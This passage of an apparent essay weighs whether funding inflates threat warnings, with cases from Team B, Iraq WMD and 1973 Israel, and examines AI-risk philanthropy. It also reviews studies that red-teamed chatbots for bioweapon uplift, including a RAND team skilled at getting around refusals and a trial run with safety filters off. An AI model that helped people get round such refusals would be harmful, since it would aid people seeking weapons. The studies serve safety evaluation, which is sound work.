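By the mid-1970s the complaint had reversed, and a board of outside advisers to President Gerald Ford believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet weapons. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three panels of outsiders examine the secret data. Two of them studied Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and became famous as "Team B". Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that the organizers had picked people known to take a "more somber view" than the agencies did.

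Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Most American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies assumed Soviet leaders did too. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also concluded that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235 (Cahn 1993, *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*). Cahn, a former arms-control official and a critic of the exercise, also says that Team B found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines and took this as a hint that a well-hidden one might exist. In 1993, after a three-year study, Congress's auditors concluded that military officials had exaggerated the Soviet threat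 in the 1980s, including the number and effectiveness of Soviet air defences.

Team B's work benefited people who wanted a larger military and a harder line toward Moscow. Pipes and two other members had leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a group formed in March 1976 to warn the public about the Soviet buildup. Cahn connects Team B's work to the trillion-dollar rearmament that followed, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the election of Ronald Reagan would have increased spending anyway. There is little sign that money changed the members' opinions. The organizers chose them for opinions they already held, which is a selection effect.

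The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reached much the same view in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The senators approved of outside review and found the technical panels useful, but they thought the choice of members had "predetermined" what Team B would say about Soviet aims. They declined to judge whether Team B was right. The exercise was only half of what the argument for paid advocates requires, because nobody appointed a panel to look equally hard for signs that the agencies were overstating the threat.

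Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that mirror-imaging continues to distort American assessments of rivals. That may be true even though Team B's forecasts were poor, since critics can correctly identify a flaw in a method and still make less accurate forecasts themselves.

Caspar Weinberger, who ran the Defense Department for most of the 1980s, answered the auditors by saying that officials should always assume the worst because "You can't afford to be wrong." The harm a missed threat could do is a reason to act even when its probability is low, but not a reason to overstate that probability. Senator Gary Hart made the same distinction in 1978, writing that an intelligence estimate should include a best judgement of what is likely and that nobody should bend it to justify more or less spending.

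### The case for war in Iraq

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush's administration argued that Saddam Hussein was too reckless to deter, was working with al-Qaeda, had chemical and biological weapons, and would soon have nuclear ones. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) compared these claims with the evidence available before the war and found that almost none held up.

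Kaufmann lists several signs of threat inflation. Officials may make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, assume the worst on many unrelated questions at once, or demand less proof for frightening reports than for reassuring ones. They may also use circular reasoning, as when the administration treated Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had banned weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

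The nuclear claim mattered most. Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2002 that Iraq would have nuclear weapons "fairly soon". That autumn, the CIA estimated that Iraq would need at least four to eight years to make enough material for one bomb, and the British government thought Iraq could not make the material while sanctions worked. International inspectors returned before the war and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by March 2003. American search teams found none after the invasion.

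Many political scientists expected a "marketplace of ideas" to protect democracies, because critics would expose weak arguments for war before the government could act on them. Kaufmann thinks that the marketplace failed mainly because of how American politics works, and that the administration probably could not have won support for the war without its control of secret intelligence.

Shortly before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes officials were citing as evidence of a nuclear programme were not for nuclear use. The public could not read the dissents until July 2003. Officials also quoted Hussein Kamel, a defector who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, on how Iraq had lied to inspectors,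 but left out his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.

The government was also paying for information from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Hussein's fall. When CIA and military analysts warned that the exiles' sources were unreliable, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set up an office that would accept those sources. Other analysts complained that senior officials were pressing them for useful conclusions. The analysts could resist only by leaking, and most of the leaks came after the invasion.

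Other factors helped the administration make its case. It shifted the debate from whether the United States could contain Iraq, which most experts believed it could, to whether Hussein might attack American cities, and this split the opposition party. Presidents also have more authority on foreign threats than their critics do, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the public less sceptical. Journalists mostly repeated official claims, perhaps partly because they feared losing access to officials. In a study of two weeks of television news, only 4% of the 393 people quoted were Americans who expressed doubt about the policy. By late 2002, between 70% and 90% of Americans believed that Hussein would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction.

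Kaufmann is probably too lenient on the intelligence agencies in saying that the errors were not theirs. Shortly after the article appeared, the Senate's intelligence committee found that the agencies had badly overstated what they knew about Iraqi weapons, and a presidential commission agreed in 2005. Neither found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though the commission noted that the atmosphere had not encouraged doubt. The White House did hide the dissents, but the estimates it exaggerated were already too high. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann offer competing explanations of the role of public debate.

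### The attack Israel did not expect

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather at the borders, but the day before the attack it still rated the probability of war as low. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, blamed a theory, which Israeli officers called "the concept", that Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned a limited war that did not require such air power. Israeli analysts had made roughly the mistake that Team B later called mirror-imaging.

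Nobody stood to profit from this error as the Air Force did from the missile gap, but acting on a warning was expensive because Israel relies on reservists, who must leave their jobs when called up. That spring the army had raised its readiness although military intelligence thought war unlikely, and no attack came, which made the analysts look right and the next warning harder to give. In October the error came to light only hours before the attack, when a secret source warned Israel that war would come that day. Its leaders began calling up reservists that morning, too late to have most of them in place when the fighting started. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Because military intelligence had almost sole responsibility for judging the risk of war, the commission urged the government to strengthen other agencies that could challenge it.

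### Four explanations of threat inflation

Thrall and Cramer (2009) test scholars' four main explanations for exaggeration against one another in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*.

Realists argue that governments overestimate threats because they cannot be sure how strong their rivals are or what they intend, and guessing too low could be fatal. This fits much of the missile gap, when even agencies with no missiles to buy guessed high, and most lowered their estimates once they had photographs. It does not explain why the Army's and the Air Force's estimates differed by a factor of four when both faced the same enemy and had the same evidence. It fits Iraq even less well, because the administration didn't soften its claims as inspectors reduced the uncertainty.

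Explanations from domestic politics are based on who gains at home from a threat assessment. They account for the disagreement between the services and the selective release of intelligence on Iraq, and they follow Olson's logic that people with a lot at stake shape what everyone else believes. They explain Israel's failure in 1973 less well, because the analysts there seem to have sincerely believed in a bad theory.

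Psychological explanations are more useful there. People tend to fit new facts into beliefs they already hold, and a recent shock makes similar disasters seem more likely. These habits can produce complacency as easily as alarm. Benjamin Friedman, in the Cato Institute chapter on defence politics, thinks scholars use misperception as an explanation too often. He argues that it makes their expertise seem valuable and suggests technical remedies that threaten nobody's interests, but that it ignores lying.

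Constructivists argue that a society's shared ideas about itself and its enemies determine what it sees as a threat. Another Cato Institute essay describes a deep American belief that the world is dangerous and that only American power keeps it peaceful. Such a belief might explain why 57% of Americans still thought in early 2004 that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. This explanation is hard to test, though, because shared ideas could explain almost any fear.

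More than one of these explanations can be true of the same case, but they suggest different remedies. Changing who pays the analysts should change their estimates if domestic politics is the main cause, but probably not if the whole profession shares a mistaken theory, because new funders will mostly hire people who believe it too. Thrall and Cramer report no neat consensus on why threat inflation succeeded even in the case of Iraq, where investigators have examined thousands of documents. The evidence on AI is thinner, so it does not justify confidence that money alone explains the alarm.

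### The trouble with choosing cases

Scholars usually study threat inflation by choosing episodes in which it happened. For example, *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh 2007) discusses three, including Iraq and early estimates of the Soviet threat. Such studies can show how officials exaggerate but not how often. Ten inflated warnings would be much more alarming if governments had issued twenty in total than if they had issued a thousand. Kaufmann acknowledges that one case cannot show whether Iraq was typical. He wants researchers to compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at inflation in countries with different political systems.

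Missed threats are harder to count than exaggerated ones. People can discover that a threat was exaggerated by looking for the missiles and finding too few, but they usually learn that one was understated through a disaster or by luck, as when defectors revealed how much of the Soviet biological weapons programme the West had missed. If a government ignores a serious danger and nothing happens, historians may never record the case. The published cases could therefore make exaggeration look more common, relative to understatement, than it is.

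### How far the comparison with AI holds

In each of these cases, a few people held the evidence and outsiders could not check it. AI companies are in a similar position when they test models that nobody else can use. A company could make a danger look smaller by publishing its reassuring results and keeping its staff's objections private, much as the White House made Iraq look more dangerous by keeping the dissents private. Secrecy can also discredit an honest correction, as it did after the U-2 flights. If a company says a feared ability turned out to be harmless but will not release the tests, suspicious listeners have little reason to believe it.

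Proving that something is absent is also difficult with AI models. Evaluators who look for a dangerous ability and don't find it cannot be sure that a better test would also find nothing. They can reasonably say so, but they would be wrong to treat the failed search as a sign of danger, as Cahn says Team B did with submarine detection. Satellites could settle the missile question because launch sites are large and the Soviet Union had a limited area to photograph. No one can survey everything an AI model might do in the same way, so mistaken estimates could last longer than the missile gap did.

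The comparison is weaker for the nonprofits. They cannot classify a critic's analysis or speak with a president's authority, and they publish much of their evidence. They also have rich opponents, which the Air Force mostly lacked. The Iraq case is therefore a better guide to what AI companies and governments might do than to what the nonprofits do.

The nonprofits have more in common with the Iraqi exiles, who supplied evidence to a funder that already wanted a particular answer. A donor who already fears AI could tempt a nonprofit to do the same. But any competent critic can examine a published experiment, unlike the exiles' sources, which were open only to officials with security clearances. Critics can't check the work this way when a nonprofit relies on a company's confidential data, and their scrutiny is of little use when the claim is about a future nobody can yet test.

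## How charities raise money and whether donors reward alarm

Charities can raise small sums from many people or large sums from a few rich donors. Small donors can't check most of what a charity tells them, which makes exaggeration easier. Large donors can check more, but a charity that depends on one has a strong reason to agree with that donor. AI risk groups have mostly relied on large donors, while much of the research on fundraising concerns aid agencies and public appeals, so only some of its findings apply to these groups.

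### Aid groups that kept quiet

In *The NGO Scramble*, Cooley and Ron (2002) studied what happens when aid organizations compete for short contracts. From about 165 interviews in three places, they found that charities with insecure funding behaved much like companies.

In Kyrgyzstan, Western donors hired companies on one-year renewable contracts to help the government reform its economy. Donors often asked Kyrgyz officials whether to renew a contract, so the companies had a reason to stay quiet when those officials gutted the reforms. The US aid agency hired one company to help draft a new tax code. Politicians filled the code with exemptions, and tax revenue fell. In 2001 the agency renewed the company's project for the eighth consecutive year. Cooley and Ron found only one project, among dozens, that a contractor had ended because officials would not cooperate.

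Charities did something similar in Goma, Zaire, where more than 200 aid groups gathered after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Hutu militants, some of them suspected of war crimes, were using the refugee camps as bases and selling some relief supplies. One respected charity, which Cooley and Ron call "Refugee Help", saw the problem but never protested strongly. At the peak of the crisis, its work in Goma was paying 13% of its headquarters costs, and the UN could easily have given its contracts to a quieter group. During one security scare, a rival signalled that it would take over immediately if Refugee Help stopped deliveries. The Belgian branch of Médecins Sans Frontières, which had stopped bidding for contracts in Goma, did campaign against the militants.

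In Bosnia, the Red Cross, UN troops and European monitors all wanted to inspect prison camps, and local commanders evaded inspection by playing them off against one another.

Cooley and Ron studied only three cases, so they cannot say how common such behaviour is. But in Kyrgyzstan and Goma, insecure funding made organizations hide bad news about their own work, which is closer to understatement than to alarm. A third-party evaluator could face the same pressure if an AI company can choose among several evaluators and drop the one that complains. A nonprofit could also face it if its grant is about to expire and its latest experiment found no sign of the danger the nonprofit was set up to study.

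### Causes reshaped to suit supporters

Foreign support can also change what a movement says it is fighting for. *Merchants of Morality* (Bob, 2002) describes the Ogoni, a small ethnic group in Nigeria's oil-producing delta. In the early 1990s they asked Greenpeace, Amnesty International and others to support their demands for political rights and a fairer share of oil revenue. The organizations declined because they found the claims unsubstantiated, too complicated and too political. Ogoni leaders then began to emphasize the damage the oil company Shell was doing to their land, and Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club soon joined their campaign.

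Mexico's Zapatista rebels made a similar change. Their call for socialism in 1994 attracted little interest, so they dropped it and became famous as opponents of globalization. In 1996 another rebel group in southern Mexico demanded an old-fashioned communist revolution, and hardly anyone abroad noticed. Bob later developed both main cases in a book, *The Marketing of Rebellion*, using documents and more than 45 interviews with activists and leaders of international organizations.

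The Ogoni did not need to invent anything. Shell disputed their accusations, but the environmental groups checked and supported them. The grievances that the world heard about did change, however, and some supporters later regretted that the demand for self-government had received less attention. Heiss and Kelley (2017) describe the same tendency among international charities, which may drop goals they value in favour of goals that donors will pay for.

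AI researchers could also describe their work to match what funders support. Someone who studies why software fails might describe the work as preventing an AI catastrophe if grants are available for that, which would make the field look more worried than its members are.

Bob also describes a check on exaggeration. Large organizations such as Human Rights Watch act as gatekeepers, with the staff to investigate a distant group's claims and a reputation to lose by endorsing false ones. A movement that needs their help must therefore produce evidence that a public appeal might not require.

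### Does frightening people work?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results for 248 groups of people, with a total of 27,372 participants. Most of the messages were about health topics such as smoking or HIV. On average, the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw it was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

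Very frightening messages were no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones in the 21 groups that allowed a comparison. The estimated difference was −0.05, with an uncertainty range of −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

Messages had a larger effect when they told people they could do something about the danger (0.43) than when they did not (0.21). By this standard, telling people that AI will almost certainly kill them whatever they do is a poor way to persuade them. Messages that stressed both how bad a harm would be and how likely it was to affect the reader had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only how bad it would be. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that leaving out the probability makes a warning more persuasive.

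Unlike these experiments, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) measured donations. The researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about one hungry girl and saw her picture gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

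Other participants first read a short explanation that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 when shown the girl and $1.26 when shown the statistics. The explanation reduced donations to the girl without noticeably increasing donations to the people described by the statistics.

The finding that people give more to an identified victim may not be reliable. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in a database of repeated studies, lists one attempt to reproduce it. Maier and colleagues published that attempt in 2024 and found no sign of the effect. An experiment with 2,003 Americans that repeated a similar older study found no difference either.

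If the effect is real, it should make fundraising harder for charities focused on extinction, because they have no victim to show donors. A charity for teenagers harmed by chatbots would find it much easier to write an appeal. Fear seems to persuade people a little, but these experiments give no reason to think that the most extreme warning about AI would raise the most money from the public.

### When many charities want the same donors

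Even if frightening appeals raise little extra money overall, a charity might use them to take donors from its rivals. A simple contest shows how wasteful this sort of competition can become. Suppose donors will give $10 million however the charities behave, and divide it in proportion to what each charity spends on fundraising. If a charity spends *f* and all the charities together spend *F*, it receives 10*f*/*F*, in millions. It will keep spending more until another dollar of fundraising brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when

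10(*F* − *f*)/*F*² = 1.

With *n* identical charities, *f* is *F*/*n*, and total fundraising spending is 10(*n* − 1)/*n* million dollars. Two charities would together spend $5 million of the $10 million on fundraising, and ten would spend $9 million. The charities would all be better off if everyone spent less, but any charity that cut back alone would lose donations to the others.

Gani Aldashev and Thierry Verdier developed a fuller model in *Goodwill Bazaar* (2010). In the model, charities do different kinds of work and divide their time between that work and fundraising. As the number of charities grows, each spends more time fundraising if total donations are fixed, but less if the charities can bring in new donors and cooperate in doing so.

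Aldashev and Verdier's model is about effort rather than honesty, but exaggeration could work in a similar way. If one group's alarming letter takes donors from another, the second has a reason to write a more alarming one, and the public ends up more frightened although neither group has gained. If the letter persuades people to start giving to AI safety in general, the group that sent it gets only part of the benefit, so it has less reason to risk its reputation by exaggerating. Groups that campaigned jointly would have more reason to exaggerate, because they would share the gains.

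### Three million homeless people

In the early 1980s Mitch Snyder and other activists at the Community for Creative Non-Violence, which ran a shelter in Washington, said that between 2 and 3 million Americans were homeless. Journalists and politicians repeated the figure for years. In 1984 the US housing department estimated that 250,000 to 350,000 people were homeless on a typical night.

When Congress asked Snyder about the figure, he said such numbers were meaningless and activists had supplied one only because Americans insist on quantifying everything. He also said the movement would lose influence and resources if it accepted the government's figure. Other advocates argued that many homeless people hide from anyone trying to count them, and that the Reagan administration wanted a low number to avoid spending money on the problem.

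The advocates were partly right. Martha Burt and Barbara Cohen of the Urban Institute later estimated that 500,000 to 600,000 people were homeless during one week in March 1987. This was well above the government's figure, though homelessness may have grown in the meantime, and Snyder's figure was still roughly four or five times too high. A count of everyone who was homeless at some point in a year would have been much larger, but the activists had not based their figure on such a count.

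Money was hardly Snyder's motive, since he lived in the shelter himself. He thought a large number would help people in desperate need, and reporters wanted a number. A sincere advocate for an AI safety law could reason the same way, but researchers could not correct that advocate's figure by counting, as they did with homeless people.

### What expert donors reward

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe AI risk work as led by an elite, unlike mass movements such as animal welfare or climate action. Their account is partly an insider's, because Campos runs an AI safety nonprofit. The field began with a small group of private donors and still has close ties to its major funders, so frightening letters to the public can't explain much of its early growth. The pressures that Bob, Cooley and Ron describe are more relevant, because they arise when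 an organization needs a few powerful supporters.

Expert donors can limit funding for weak research even when it supports their fears. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked outside experts to assess technical papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders were among the most pessimistic people in the field. The reviews were mostly unenthusiastic, so Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, less than it would have given for work it admired, and published its reservations. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had strongly praised a newer result. Open Philanthropy was clearly judging the research as well as its conclusion, but it also gave the institute some credit for raising the alarm. It justified the first grant partly as recognition that the institute had described the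 danger early.

An expert who shares an applicant's assumptions may not think to question them. Campos and Schiff mention the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", shaped by online communities with unusual ideas about rationality and the far future. They also point out that some of the feared events could happen only in the future, so donors get little feedback on whether their grants are working.

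Individual grantmakers also have a lot of influence. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Its staff were also increasingly choosing projects and recruiting people to lead them, instead of waiting for applications. This may fill real gaps, but few grantmakers will seek out founders who think those gaps are unimportant.

Some funders have paid people to disagree with them. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI at 15%, assuming someone built such AI by 2070, and would pay for arguments that moved this figure in either direction. FTX collapsed two months later, and the fund shut down.

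Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and split $225,000 among six winning essays. Most argued for less worry. One put the chance of a particularly feared kind of AI deception below 1%, and another argued from financial markets that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy had also published outside reviews of a report on AI risk by its employee Joseph Carlsmith. The reviewers' own estimates of the danger ranged from far below 0.001% to above 70%.

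Prizes are a small part of what a funder rewards. First prize in the 2023 contest was $50,000, which might pay one researcher for several months, while a career or a laboratory needs grants that a funder renews. Some sceptics have had such grants too. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and several Epoch researchers publicly doubted that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. In 2025 three of them started a company that aims to automate most human work, an unlikely result if the donor had been paying only for alarm.

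Still, these are a few well-known examples, and a funder has good reason to advertise its tolerance. A better test would compare grant renewal rates for researchers whose results made AI look safer with those for equally good researchers whose results made it look more dangerous. There seems to be no such published comparison. Rejected applications are mostly private, and sceptics who expect a refusal may never apply.

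## Biosecurity: funded warnings and what tests later found

Since 2023, many of the groups that worry about AI have warned that chatbots could help people make biological weapons. This warning is easier to test than a claim about human extinction, because researchers can give some people a chatbot, give others only the internet, and compare what each group achieves. They call any improvement that comes from the AI "uplift". American officials had already spent much of the 2000s warning about bioterrorism that didn't involve AI.

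### After the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Within a few years, annual federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars to several billion. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader, called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today". He wanted a research effort larger than the one that built the atomic bomb.

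Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, wrote that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat of bioterrorism for a decade. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) welcomed his report as a corrective. Leitenberg later cited a series of alarming reports and commissions in autumn 2008. That December, a commission created by Congress said that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless governments acted urgently, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, though the commission could reply that governments did act.

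The longer record also supports Leitenberg's view. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in a database covering 50 years of terrorism were biological. Those 36 killed about nine people in total. This record doesn't rule out a rare, enormous attack, which most of the warnings were about, but it makes the phrase "the greatest existential threat" hard to defend.

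It is much less clear that the exaggeration was deliberate. Spending rose after a real attack, when even a disinterested analyst would have thought another more likely. But the money did change what scientists studied. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter that biodefence was drawing research away from germs that caused far more disease. Many laboratories then had a reason to want the concern to last, whether or not they had helped to create it.

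Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study the history of weapons programmes, argued that attacks were so rare partly because making biological weapons takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down. In 2002, scientists in New York made poliovirus from published genetic information. Vogel found that their work depended on skills that members of the laboratory had learned from one another, though many commentators had taken it as proof that anyone could follow the recipe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even well-funded weapons programmes struggled when their scientists were badly managed or isolated. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed.

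The anthrax letters fit this account well. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had learned the relevant skills over a career. If that is right, a programme that trains many more people to handle dangerous germs might add to the risk it is meant to reduce.

### The programme the West missed

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this believable.

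American intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet weapons programme, but they learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them, and people could easily make the mistake of assuming that Soviet leaders agreed, even without a financial motive.

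Leitenberg later co-wrote one of the fullest histories of the Soviet programme, so he hardly dismissed biological weapons in general. He thought governments worried too much about terrorists and had worried too little about states. The same field made both errors at once, so an overall verdict that experts "exaggerated the biological threat" would be incomplete. The Soviet case is consistent with the work on tacit knowledge, because the programme needed thousands of specialists and many years.

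### The first warnings about chatbots

A chatbot might weaken the barrier that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described if it could give a beginner the advice that once came from an experienced colleague. In June 2023, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and four co-authors described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and offered general advice. They suggested that such tools could soon put pandemic agents within reach of people with little training.

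Esvelt co-founded SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine. It also tested only what a chatbot would tell the students, not what they could do with the answer.

Companies were giving similar warnings. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate committee that within two or three years, AI might fill in the steps that textbooks and search engines left out. This warning was better than most because it gave a time frame.

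RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, ran one of the first controlled tests. In a preliminary report in October 2023, it said that chatbots could produce worrying text but left the question of its practical effect to later research. Some newspapers nevertheless reported that AI could help plan attacks.

For the full study, Mouton and colleagues organized 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers. Each team had seven weeks to plan one of four imaginary attacks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan such an attack.

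With so few teams, the study could have missed a real effect. One of the chatbots also refused many questions, so its users went back to Google. An extra team skilled at getting around such refusals produced the highest-scoring plan, but apparently because it read scientific papers carefully, not because of the chatbot.

RAND funded the study with its own income and money from donors it did not name. Open Philanthropy has recommended a $14 million gift to RAND, which RAND's president assigned to biosecurity, but there is no evidence that this money paid for the study. If it did, a donor worried about AI helped fund a study that made AI look less dangerous.

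OpenAI published a similar experiment in January 2024, with 50 biologists and 50 students. Biologists who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those who had only the internet, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that the biologists' gain would have been significant under an ordinary test, and wasn't only because OpenAI had applied a strict correction for measuring many outcomes. Meta's collaborative election studies used a similarly strict standard for possible harms. The correction is defensible, but OpenAI chose it for a test of whether its own product was dangerous.

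Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should not treat such early results as conclusive. Months after RAND's null result, *Nature* published another warning, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which RAND reposted on its website. No null result can contradict the title's claim that AI "could" pose such risks. But the RAND study had tested only the chatbots of 2023, and RAND also called for continued monitoring in its conclusions.

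### A test that chatbots passed

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both of which have received money from Open Philanthropy, released the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The model did better than 94% of the experts, a figure that was widely repeated.

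The test's designers chose questions whose answers are hard to find in books, so the results made the tacit-knowledge argument look weaker. But the test compared a chatbot with experts and involved no laboratory work. A beginner may spend a week acting on a wrong answer that an expert might have recognized as wrong.

Companies acted before anyone had measured that difference. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that its system could help a beginner cause severe harm. Neither company exaggerated the threat by doing this, because both said they were uncertain.

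### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of beginners doing real laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks using harmless materials. Three of the tasks formed the core of the trial because together they resembled the main stages of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots, which included Claude Opus 4 and o3, ran without their usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and hardly any instructions.

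Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The researchers had registered this measure before the trial began. They found no significant difference, even with a one-sided test, which makes uplift easier to detect.

However, the group with chatbots did better on four of the five tasks. On the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with a chatbot and 55% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Chatbot users also got further through most of the procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

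The trial could reliably detect only a large effect. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 19% of people would finish the core tasks without a chatbot and 40% with one. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

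### Who was surprised

Before they knew the results, 77 forecasters predicted what the trial would find. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median predictions.

| Forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
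|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists most overestimated how many beginners would succeed, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work once was. The biosecurity experts' guesses fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. If working on biological threats for a living had produced the error, the biosecurity experts should have been the furthest off. Even the superforecasters expected chatbots to double the success rate. The groups were small, so their order could be partly luck, but an overestimate this widely shared looks more like an honest error than one that funding produced.

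After seeing the results, many forecasters changed their estimates slightly. They had estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial bears on only one of many ways an outbreak could start.

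### Did funders publish results that hurt their case?

Three organizations paid for the trial: Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent biological catastrophes; the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading AI companies; and the Packard Foundation. Sentinel Bio had some reason to hope for a frightening result, and the AI companies for a reassuring one. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which advised on the design and authorized publication. Vogel, the scholar of tacit knowledge, was also on the board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

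Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the $1.9 million trial, published the results six months after the last session. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reported the lack of a significant advantage before the more positive signs, and noted that the outcome had surprised many experts. One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for the evaluator METR (2026), said that the trial had led several people to lower their estimates of the danger. The decision to run the trial and publish these results is good evidence against the strongest form of the inflation hypothesis, in which groups whose funding depends on a danger avoid looking for evidence against it or hide what they find.

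It is weaker evidence that such groups treat all results alike. In autumn 2026 SecureBio published two articles that each questioned a reason to worry less. The October article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, was about tacit knowledge in general. In it, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) write that people confuse expert judgement, which takes years to acquire, with basic laboratory skills, which take weeks. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the beginners completed one supposedly difficult task without any AI. But about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even with the materials and equipment provided.

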